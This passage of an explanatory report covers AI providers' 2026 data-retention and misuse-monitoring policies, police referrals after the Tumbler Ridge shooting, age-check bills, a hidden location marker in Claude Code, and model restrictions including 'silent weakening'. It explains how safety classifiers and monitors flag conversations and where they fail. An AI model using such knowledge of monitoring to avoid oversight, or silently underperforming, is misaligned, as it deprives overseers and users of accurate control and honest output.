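| **Innocent** | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier flags about 10,100 conversations, and fewer than 1% of them are malicious. If reviewers open every flagged conversation, nearly all the people whose messages they read will have done nothing wrong.

That supports describing monitoring as a privacy violation, but the same table also supports describing it as responsible governance. The classifier leaves 99.9% of innocent conversations unflagged, and reviewers can find nearly every attacker by reading one conversation in a thousand. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take about 840 hours, or roughly a month's work for five people.

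In this example, human reviewers intrude on innocent users' privacy but also protect them from the classifier's mistakes. If the company closed accounts based on a flag alone, it would shut out about 10,000 innocent users (assuming each conversation came from a different user) to stop 99 attackers.

Storing conversations can reduce false alarms. Suppose a second program compares each flagged conversation with the same customer's earlier ones, clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps all the correct flags. Reviewers would then open about 600 conversations, and one in six would be malicious. According to Forrester, Anthropic says reducing false alarms is one of the rule's purposes. But all 10 million conversations would stay in storage for a month, during which a thief could steal them or a court could order their disclosure.

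The share of flags that are false depends on how common misuse is. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were malicious, the same classifier would produce 9,900 correct flags and about as many false ones. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a company's advertised 99% detection rate about how many innocent users' conversations its staff will read. They would need the number of flags, the share that reviewers confirmed, and the number of accounts closed and later restored. Neither Anthropic's announcements of its storage rules nor OpenAI's offer includes these figures.

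Anthropic says it currently keeps data beyond 30 days only in "rare" cases. Flags are also rare in the example, at one conversation in a thousand, but if every flag triggered this exception to deletion, about 10,000 innocent conversations would be kept past the limit.

### The rule of June 9

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied to both models on every platform that offered them, and to any later model Anthropic judged similarly capable.

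Few customers had to change anything, because Anthropic already kept the conversations of individual subscribers and of companies that used its ordinary chat product. The change affected organizations that had zero data retention and reached Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, its programming tool Claude Code, or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These were often the customers with the most sensitive data, since they had specifically arranged for no storage.

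An organization buying directly from Anthropic could limit the rule's effect by switching storage on for one workspace, a separate area for a team or project, and leaving the others as they were. Forrester wrote that the rule offered no opt-out, which was true of the new models. Older models kept their existing terms, so a customer that refused storage could still use Opus 4.8, but in practice it had to choose between confidentiality and the best model available.

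Anthropic paired the rule with the limits on staff access described earlier. The company wrote in September that the policy "was not motivated by a desire to train on enterprise data", a motive some customers had suspected, and that it had never trained on such data without explicit permission.

In an August risk report cited in *The Batch*'s comparison, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and warned of commercial harm if competitors did not adopt a similar one. Anthropic wrote this two months after the rule began, when complaints had already arrived, so it does not prove that the company foresaw the objections. Still, the rule fits badly with the theory that Anthropic uses safety measures to gain an advantage over rivals, because it gave them a selling point.

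The rule was initially in effect only briefly. On June 12, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models from all users, citing a federal export control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The models later returned with the storage requirement in place.

### What customers objected to

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Bedrock customers, many of whom had chosen the service because Amazon promised that model makers would never see their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that Bedrock was valuable only as a "neutral place between companies and model providers". Without that neutrality, in his view, it was Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

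The objections were often legal. Under European data protection law, a company must account for every firm that processes personal data on its behalf. Farris pointed out that adding Anthropic to the chain meant amending contracts, updating records and reconsidering the legal basis for each use. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner on Reddit who called the rule "a deal breaker" and guessed that many German and European companies would agree.

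A health care customer raised a similar problem under American law, which requires organizations that handle patient records to sign a business associate agreement with any outside firm that receives those records. The customer had one with Amazon and asked whether Anthropic would offer one for data sent through Bedrock.

Keeping prompts also hindered research. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it could no longer be sure the puzzles were secret if Anthropic stored them.

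Farris also objected to how the launch was handled, and mainly blamed Amazon. The setting that permitted data sharing went live at the same time as the models, without warning to security teams, and a single command could switch it on for a whole account. Amazon created a control that let an organization block such changes. But according to Farris, it heavily publicized the new capability and published the instructions for the control later, without an announcement.

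Stored data can also end up in court. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. Deleting data after 30 days protects users less than never storing it, because a court can suspend the deletion.

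European data protection rules protect personal data rather than trade secrets, and they allow a company to store personal data if it has a valid legal basis and suitable safeguards. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstated the legal problem when it reported that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates those rules. Storage was not illegal in itself, though the retention requirement made compliance slower and more expensive for these firms and may have made it impossible for some. Another Reddit user quoted by InfoQ reminded fellow customers that keeping prompts to look for misuse is different from training a model on them.

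Anonymous comments show what people objected to, but not how many customers shared those objections. *The Batch* reported in its comparison that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gave no number. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's admission that many of the enterprises it worked with, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

### Did the data leave Amazon's systems?

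In June, Anthropic and Amazon contradicted each other about whether Bedrock customers' data would stay within AWS. AWS warned in its launch post that a customer's data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary", while Anthropic told customers on its help page that "retained data stays in your AWS environment". In another notice, AWS (2026) contradicted its own launch post by promising that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure".

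Farris suggested that both companies could be right if the text stays in Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. He added that neither company had confirmed this in writing.

Amazon's technical documentation is the best guide because it describes the permission customers had to give. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* said Amazon shared customers' prompts and answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days. Amazon called the required setting "provider_data_share". An answer from about July in *Amazon Bedrock*, on Amazon's support forum AWS re:Post, still listed that setting as required for Fable 5.

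By September 1 Amazon had changed the arrangement. Its notice for the next model required a new setting called "aws_review", under which Amazon stores the text and its own employees do any human review. The notice survives in a copy, HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* adds that Bedrock does not share content with model makers "today" and labels the older setting legacy.

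The contradiction is therefore largely a matter of dates. In June, a Bedrock customer had to let Amazon pass its data to Anthropic. Since September at the latest, the data has stayed with Amazon, as Anthropic's page had described from the start. It is still unclear whether any text left Amazon during the summer, because permission to share does not prove that sharing took place, and the word "today" does not cover the earlier months. Having to grant the permission was already a problem for a hospital's lawyers.

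### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its redesign, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, on September 1. It had consulted experts from the largest American banks, along with companies such as Mastercard, Visa and Comcast. Anthropic said the discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100. A public beta followed in November, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported it on November 23.

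The system still stores prompts and answers, but in the customer's own cloud account. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the access logs. Software scans recent prompts and answers for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.

When the programs find something, they create a report called a Safety Case. Pogorelec explains that the report contains no prompts or answers and the customer's security team can feed it into the software they already use for other alerts. The team then looks up the conversation in its own storage and decides what happened.

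Employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider do not read the text, and neither company keeps a copy once the text has moved to the customer's storage. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the cloud provider runs the scanning programs and the data stays in the provider's environment. Microsoft's cloud was not yet part of the beta in late November.

The scanning programs still have to read everything, and software has to decrypt a prompt to scan it, wherever the prompt is stored. *The Batch*'s comparison distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. In a September statement quoted by CX Today, Anthropic said the new system gives customers "complete privacy". That is an exaggeration unless privacy means only that no outside person reads the text, since an outside company's software still does.

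Some press coverage also overstated the change. CX Today reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped its storage requirement, whereas The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported more accurately that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Customers gained control over where the data is stored and who reads it.

The redesign also moves the work of reviewing alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security teams, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". At the error rates in the earlier example, a bank with 100,000 conversations a month would receive about 100 false alarms and one real one. The bank's staff are already cleared to see its secrets, so their review of a false alarm is less intrusive than a review by Anthropic would be. But a team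 that finds 100 false alarms for each real attack may stop looking carefully. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

This design alerts the customer, which makes sense when a thief has stolen a bank's password but is useless when the customer is the attacker, such as a shell company that criminals set up. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organizations, which probably reduces that danger. Other organizations that had zero data retention remain under the June rule if they want the newest models.

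From September, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no storage until the new system was ready. On Bedrock, this arrangement runs to December 31, 2026, according to Amazon's abuse-detection page. Anthropic was therefore willing to forgo, for up to four months, the storage it had made compulsory in June.

Anthropic may have considered large, well-known customers unlikely to misuse the models, in which case the June rule covered more customers than safety required. Or it may have feared losing them to OpenAI, in which case commercial pressure outweighed a safeguard that the company had described as necessary. Both explanations may be partly true, and either would cast doubt on the claim that every customer's prompts had to be stored.

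### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI promised on August 19 to keep zero data retention available for its most capable models, and previewed a system called *Private Safety Processing*. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was preparing to soften its retention rule. OpenAI's announcement referred to "some recent frontier-model deployments" that had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It did not name Anthropic, but Axios compared the two companies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

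The two systems are very similar. In OpenAI's, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated programs look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI receives a short signal with the type and severity of the suspected activity, and the customer receives the full alert.

That signal is the main difference. OpenAI may use it to decide whether to act against an account, without its employees seeing the conversation. The customer can appeal by choosing to share the relevant text. The signal helps with dishonest customers because someone other than the suspect learns of the alert. But OpenAI may also penalize a customer based on a label, which is risky if most flags are false.

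| | Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the text** | Anthropic or a cloud provider, for 30 days | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| **Who reads flagged text** | Approved reviewers at Anthropic (by September, Amazon's own staff on Bedrock) | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI only if the customer shares it |
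| **What the developer's employees can see** | The flagged conversation | No conversation text | The type and severity of the alert |
| **Who can use it** | Required of customers with zero data retention who wanted the new models | Eligible organizations | Eligible business customers |

OpenAI's zero retention has exceptions too. Federal law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its systems flag as such and has employees check them. On Bedrock, Amazon by default keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and eligible customers have to request full zero retention. Amazon still stores far less under this default than under the rule for Fable 5, where it keeps all traffic.

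"Zero data retention" has also become less literal. Under both new systems, someone stores the prompts for a time, and "zero" describes what the developer keeps. The two designs have much in common, but OpenAI presented its design as keeping a promise, and Anthropic presented its own as solving a dilemma.

In August, *The Batch* concluded in a comparison that neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company claims it cannot see, or published an independent audit of its design. The article discloses the involvement of Andrew Ng, who sits on the board of Amazon, which competes for the trust of some of the same customers. The criticism was fair at the time. Anthropic has since described its system in more detail, but its own description is not an independent audit.

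### Customers, commentators and the absence of politicians

Party politicians played no visible part in this dispute. The criticism in InfoQ, Securosis, Forrester and *The Batch* came from customers, a security researcher, consultants and the outlets' own writers, and none of the four quoted a member of Congress, a candidate or a White House official. David Sacks attacked Anthropic over regulation that summer, but the exchange in August was about a federal agency and the concentration of power, not stored prompts.

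The absence is a little surprising, since a politician looking for a surveillance story could have pointed out that a California company Republicans had called "woke" was storing American businesses' confidential work. One likely reason is that the rule left ordinary subscribers' terms unchanged, so few voters had anything new to complain about. The customers it did affect had purchasing departments and could speak to Anthropic directly.

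The argument became political mainly through fear of the government. Farris asked whether customers could trust Anthropic, under Pentagon pressure, not to hand their data to an "increasingly autocratic US Government". He also cited the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. His criticism is political, but he directs it at the Trump administration and presents Anthropic as a company that might give in to pressure.

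Amazon is also an American company, so the CLOUD Act already applied to anything that European customers stored with it. Keeping prompts for 30 days changed what the authorities could demand, because under the old terms there were usually no stored prompts.

Forrester observed that the 30-day period "lines up" with a White House executive order on AI companies voluntarily sharing new models with the government before release, and concluded that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" were now adjacent ideas. But early access to a model does not give officials access to customers' conversations, and a matching number of days is no evidence that it does. Concern about government access to prompts is still reasonable, because investigators with a warrant can obtain stored prompts, as they did from OpenAI in 2025.

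This was a customer dispute, and it ended with Anthropic changing its terms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes the revision to enterprise users' concerns about how Anthropic would store and review their information. Competition probably helped, since OpenAI had publicly offered an alternative two weeks before.

### How much of the conflict was real

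Detecting slow, scattered attacks requires storing prompts from many requests and scanning them with software, but the developer does not have to hold the prompts, and its employees do not have to read them. The redesign showed that these were separate decisions. In June they had seemed to be a single choice between Anthropic detecting such attacks and customers keeping their prompts secret.

The original design therefore caused much of the conflict between privacy and safety. Customers who called the rule an unnecessary intrusion were right about where the data was stored and who read it. Anthropic also correctly argued that checking requests one at a time is inadequate, and its main competitor agreed.

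The new system does not resolve the conflict with customers who object to any automated scanning across conversations, because scanning is its purpose. It may also catch less misuse, since each company's team sees only its own alerts, while an Anthropic reviewer could notice the same attack at five companies. Automated systems might still make that connection, but Anthropic has not published detection rates for the old and new arrangements.

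The solution also covers only some customers. Banks and large technology companies negotiated for months and obtained storage under their own keys. Neither company's new system covers individual subscribers, whose conversations can include medical worries and family quarrels. The subscribers' terms still let Anthropic keep their prompts.

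## Identity checks and reports to the police

Individual subscribers cannot choose where a developer stores their conversations, and developers report a few of those conversations to the police. Developers may also ask users to prove their identity or age. These reports and checks both link what someone typed to a real person, whereas developers can check prompts without making that link.

### How a conversation reaches the police

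OpenAI has published two accounts of its procedure, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Together they describe five steps:

1. **Flag.** Automated systems, including classifiers, look for signs that a user may be planning violence.
2. **Review.** Trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on.
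3. **Investigation.** In a small share of cases, reviewers assess the level of risk more closely. Mental health experts help with difficult ones.
4. **Threshold.** Reviewers decide whether the conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".
5. **Disclosure.** If they do, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most cases of violent content end with a closed account and no call to the police. In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring users who might harm themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may warn the parent that the teenager is in acute distress, but it does not show the parent the conversation.

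When the police obtain a user's data with a warrant, they already suspect a crime, a judge has approved the request, and the company has to comply. Investigators went to OpenAI in the 2025 case where they used a prompt about Sherlock Holmes to identify a suspect. In a referral, the company goes to the police, who may never have heard of the user, and no judge is involved. A referral can therefore come before anyone is hurt, but it relies on software that examines everyone's conversations, and the company alone decides what counts as dangerous.

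### The reaction in August 2025

OpenAI disclosed the practice on August 26, 2025, in the middle of a long post about users in emotional distress. Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism that people were "incensed".

In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German technology site heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned all conversations, including those of paying customers who had refused to let it train on their data. It also asked which police force OpenAI would call. OpenAI had not answered when the article appeared. Alerting a user's local police requires knowing where the user is, so a referral policy gives a company a reason to collect locations.

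Critics cited by Storyboard18 feared "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. Someone with access to another person's account could type threats into it. Human review offers some protection, but a reviewer who sees only the text may not be able to tell who wrote it.

### Tumbler Ridge

Two months before that reaction, OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account over violent content and decided not to call the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to DW.

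OpenAI's systems had identified the account in June 2025. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the company said it had not referred the case because it had not found "credible or imminent planning." After the attack, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police information about her use of ChatGPT.

This contact was not immediate, though OpenAI called it proactive. The provincial government told reporters that OpenAI had met with provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged earlier, and had not mentioned the account. OpenAI asked for a police contact the day after the meeting, according to SeekYourSounds.

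eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter’s Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026) reported that she had a second account, so closing the first did not keep her off ChatGPT. A company that closes an account without knowing who holds it can do little to stop the same person from opening another.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

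It is uncertain whether a warning would have prevented the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Van Rootselaar had known mental health problems, so the police might have connected a warning with other information. But if OpenAI was right that the conversations contained no concrete plan, officers visiting her eight months earlier might have had no grounds to act.

By late February, OpenAI was saying that it would have reported the case to the police under the rule changes it had already made, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April it said that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to find an imminent risk.

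A lower threshold also leads to more reports about harmless users. Suppose a company closes 1,000 accounts a year for violent content and one of the holders will go on to attack someone. Reporting all 1,000 brings that person to the attention of the police, along with 999 people who were writing horror stories, venting or asking about the news. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its earlier caution, saying that a police visit can distress the account holder. Outsiders cannot judge whether the new threshold is better without knowing how many users OpenAI reports and how many of them the police consider dangerous, and neither of OpenAI's two statements gives those figures.

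### Is there a duty to warn?

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in the United States. On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and the local school board also sued, in federal court in San Francisco (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI staff recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). No court has tested that allegation or applied this duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

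On December 7, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases. The company argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a therapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). California's Supreme Court established the therapist's duty in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, after a patient told his therapist he would kill a woman and then killed her.

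The comparison with therapists helps OpenAI in one respect, because its reviewers see only text and don't know the user personally, as a therapist would. But OpenAI says that trained reviewers and mental health experts assess its hardest cases, which makes its role look more like a professional's. If the allegation about staff advice is true, the company can't easily argue that nobody there saw the danger.

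OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the model's restrictions often worked and that OpenAI's systems had many chances to detect her.

The lawsuits also raised the question of who may read her conversations. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI refused to give the chat history to the province. A federal judge later rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. Chats can therefore leave the company through civil litigation as well as through referrals and warrants.

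### What American politicians asked for

Democrats and conservatives both faulted OpenAI for sharing too little with the police. In a letter from House Democrats, the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina criticized the company for having "declined to share messages" with law enforcement before the Tumbler Ridge attack. The conservative outlet Townhall made the same complaint.

Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, argued that detailed questions about planned crimes should at least be flagged to the police, so that officers can make "their own criminal threat assessment" (WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026)). Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Capitol Releases. Uthmeier was investigating the company over several killings, including a mass shooting at Florida State University.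 OpenAI's spokesman called that shooting a tragedy but said ChatGPT was "not responsible", News From The States reported.

Uthmeier proposed making a business liable if an AI system it owns, controls or distributes is involved in a crime. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims and a court-ordered monitor, according to State AG Report. When he announced the plan in September 2026, nobody had drafted the bill. The law would not require companies to report users, but the threat of liability would give them a strong reason to report anyone who looked risky.

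No bill in Congress appears to require developers to tell the police about users' threats. The similar-sounding AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, concerns the behavior of models rather than users. According to PYMNTS, it would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents involving their AI systems, such as a model trying to evade human oversight.

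Two California bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, would involve parents instead. According to ArcaMax, one version of the bills would alert a parent with a linked account if a child communicated in a particularly concerning way.

A law that required companies to report the threats they find, but not to search for them, would resemble the law on child abuse images, which courts have accepted. But it would also give companies a reason to search less carefully, because they would have to report only what they found.

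### Age checks and the GUARD Act

Bills to protect children have gone further in Congress than any proposal on police reports. The best known is the GUARD Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2026) lists seven Republican sponsors, including Tom Cotton, Mike Lee and Katie Britt, and thirteen Democratic sponsors, including Richard Blumenthal, Chris Murphy and Dick Durbin.

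As introduced, the bill would make chatbot companies verify users' ages, disclose that a chatbot is not human, and block minors from "AI companions", systems that simulate friendship or therapy. Companies could face civil and criminal penalties, according to Fox News' *Mother sues AI chatbot company after daughter takes her own life*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, and sent an amended text to the full Senate in May 2026.

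The two lead sponsors gave compatible reasons. Hawley spoke of a "moral duty to enact bright-line rules", and Blumenthal said that nobody could trust "Big Tech companies or AI enterprises" to follow their consciences. Their remedy fits awkwardly with their distrust of the companies, because in practice the chatbot company or a contractor would collect the proof of age.

Age checks also affect adults, because a company cannot identify 16-year-olds without checking everyone who might be 16. Companies usually ask for an identity document, estimate age from a photograph or infer it from how a person uses the service. A document is the most reliable of these, but it can link a user's legal name to years of private questions. EFF opposed the GUARD Act for this reason, and argued that requiring companies to verify every user amounts to surveillance.

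The CHATBOT Act would give parents a larger role. It would require companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents control how children use chatbots, and it would ban targeted advertising to minors, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Its lead sponsors are Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, joined by one more senator from each party. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), supporters point to reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm and showing minors sexual material.

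Committee staff told Axios they wanted a bill that could survive a First Amendment challenge, because many state laws on children's online safety had not. Age checks are vulnerable to such challenges because they can also keep adults from lawful speech. Family accounts probably intrude less on adults without children, but they do little for a child whose parents never set one up.

### Checking customers' identities

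The federal government's main attempt to identify the customers of AI infrastructure began before ChatGPT. On his last full day in office in January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American computers anonymously.

In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have added a requirement for cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule was still not final when Trump returned to office a year later. He then revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting requirement but kept his own order on customer identity.

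The proposal would have covered companies that rent computing power to train models, not people who type questions into a chatbot. It also would not have caught a foreign hacker using a stolen American identity. A provider has to ask every new customer questions to learn which ones are foreign, so Americans would have shared the burden.

Some developers check identities voluntarily. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked certain business customers for a government-issued identity document before they can use some advanced models through its programming interface. Geoffrey Mattson, head of the identity-security firm SecureAuth, expects stricter "know your customer" checks, like those banks use against money laundering. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) reports his prediction that a provider of a very powerful model would have to certify that it "knows the intention of the customer is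 good". An identity document cannot establish a customer's intentions, and Mattson's company, which sells identity products, would benefit from such a rule.

Mattson's other argument is stronger. In June 2026 the government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. Mattson says Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down completely, because "we don't actually know who's using a model". An identity check would have reduced some users' privacy but might have kept the model available to Americans. Mattson also thinks knowing more about customers would help biologists whose legitimate questions the model's safeguards block.

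### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Anthropic also tried to identify some users without asking them. Around the end of June 2026, a developer known as Thereallo found a function in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that altered a line stating the date. The change depended partly on the computer's time zone and on the internet address to which the tool sent its requests. If the time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the line carried a signal to Anthropic's servers but still looked like normal English to a person (Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026)).

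An Anthropic engineer confirmed the function on X and called it "an experiment we launched in March". Its stated purpose was to stop unauthorized resellers and *distillation*, the practice of training a competing model on another model's answers. Anthropic quickly removed the code but had not published a detailed explanation by July 7.

The marker was about three months older than the June order on foreign nationals, which Malwarebytes suggested might have prompted it. Anthropic's dispute with Chinese companies is a better explanation. In mid-June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026).

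On July 8, a cybersecurity platform of China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reported that Alibaba had already told employees it would ban the tool from July 10. Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026).

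That reply explains why Anthropic wanted to find these users, but not why it hid the signal. A seller may reasonably check whether a buyer is in a country it does not serve, and many websites do so openly. Anthropic probably hid the marker because resellers would change their clocks once they knew about it. But programmers give Claude Code access to their files and commands, so undisclosed behavior damages trust even when the information it sends is trivial.

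"Backdoor" overstates what Thereallo found. The word usually means a hidden way into a system, but this marker sent information out. A time zone is also much less precise than a location. A check based on time zone would flag an American engineer visiting Shanghai and miss a reseller there who had set the clock to Los Angeles.

### Party or harm?

The table sets out who supported each measure and what harm it is meant to prevent.

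| Measure | Harm | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling the police about dangerous users** | Violence | James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general | Valerie Foushee and other House Democrats | Police may visit innocent people |
| **Age checks (GUARD Act)** | Harm to children | Josh Hawley and six other senators | Richard Blumenthal and twelve other senators | Adults have to prove their age too |
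| **Family accounts (CHATBOT Act)** | Harm to children | Ted Cruz and John Curtis | Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff | Courts may find that it restricts speech |
| **Identity checks by cloud providers** | Foreign cyberattacks | President Trump, in 2021 | The Biden administration, in 2024 | Customers lose anonymity |

Support for these measures depends much more on the harm they address than on party. The evidence is strongest for children, where a committee that divides on many other subjects voted unanimously. It is weaker for violence, because it consists of one attorney general's proposal and one letter rather than a vote, and because politicians rarely defend a company's silence after a school shooting. On foreign threats, presidents of both parties pursued the same kind of check. The loudest criticism of the Claude Code marker came from developers, Alibaba and the Chinese government.

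The parties may still disagree when they have to write the details. Uthmeier wants to punish companies whose systems are involved in crimes. The House Democrats wrote as members of a task force on gun violence, for which the parties favor very different remedies.

The reversal between August 2025 and February 2026 was not a shift from one party to the other either. The first critics were mostly users and technology writers who had just learned that OpenAI might report people to the police. The later critics were politicians, commentators and bereaved families who had learned of a person it did not report. There is no evidence that many individuals changed their minds. Each group judged the policy by one kind of mistake, either sending police to someone harmless or failing to report a killer, and any threshold for reporting will produce some of both.

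Some politicians have both concerns. Foushee, who faulted OpenAI for not sharing messages, also drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill that would require chatbot providers to keep data private and secure. The two aims are compatible if a law defines a narrow exception for threats, but they conflict if privacy rules make a company delete the earlier conversations its reviewers would need to recognize a threat.

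## Companies that withhold or limit what a model can do

A company that reports a user to the police does so after the conversation has happened. It can also try to prevent a model from giving dangerous help, by withholding the model or limiting its answers. Some of these restrictions are easier for users to see than others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the least visible restriction affected very few requests but caused the most anger.

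### Four forms of restriction

From most to least visible, the main forms are:

- **Limited release.** The company gives the model only to chosen partners. Everyone else knows that it exists and that they can't use it.
- **Open refusal.** The user asks for something and gets a refusal.
- **Visible fallback.** A weaker model answers, and a notice tells the user about the switch.
- **Silent weakening.** The model gives a worse answer than it could, and the user gets no notice.

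In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, only to organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. Partners in the release program, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models explained that Mythos Preview had made a large jump in finding and exploiting software flaws on its own.

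*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out two advantages of this approach. Anthropic could see how a small group used the model, and the partners could repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. The approach disadvantaged everyone Anthropic had not chosen, including small software companies whose products also have flaws.

In June, Anthropic used both refusal and fallback for flagged requests. On its website and apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request, and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Claude got a refusal and the reason for it, unless they had opted into the fallback. Most people chatting with Claude probably prefer a weaker answer to none. A developer may prefer the refusal, because switching models partway through an automated task can cause errors that are hard to trace.

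### The launch of June 9

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity limits removed. In its launch post, the company listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the three subjects that would trigger a fallback.

The cybersecurity safeguard uses a small program to read the model's internal activity on every request. The program passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. The safeguard deliberately covers work that could be either offensive or defensive, so it also blocks some security professionals. Anthropic directed them to Opus 4.8 through a verification program.

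The biology safeguard was broader still. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 fell back on most requests related to biology or chemistry. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes results showing that two of the three teams without specialists outperformed all three teams with them. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

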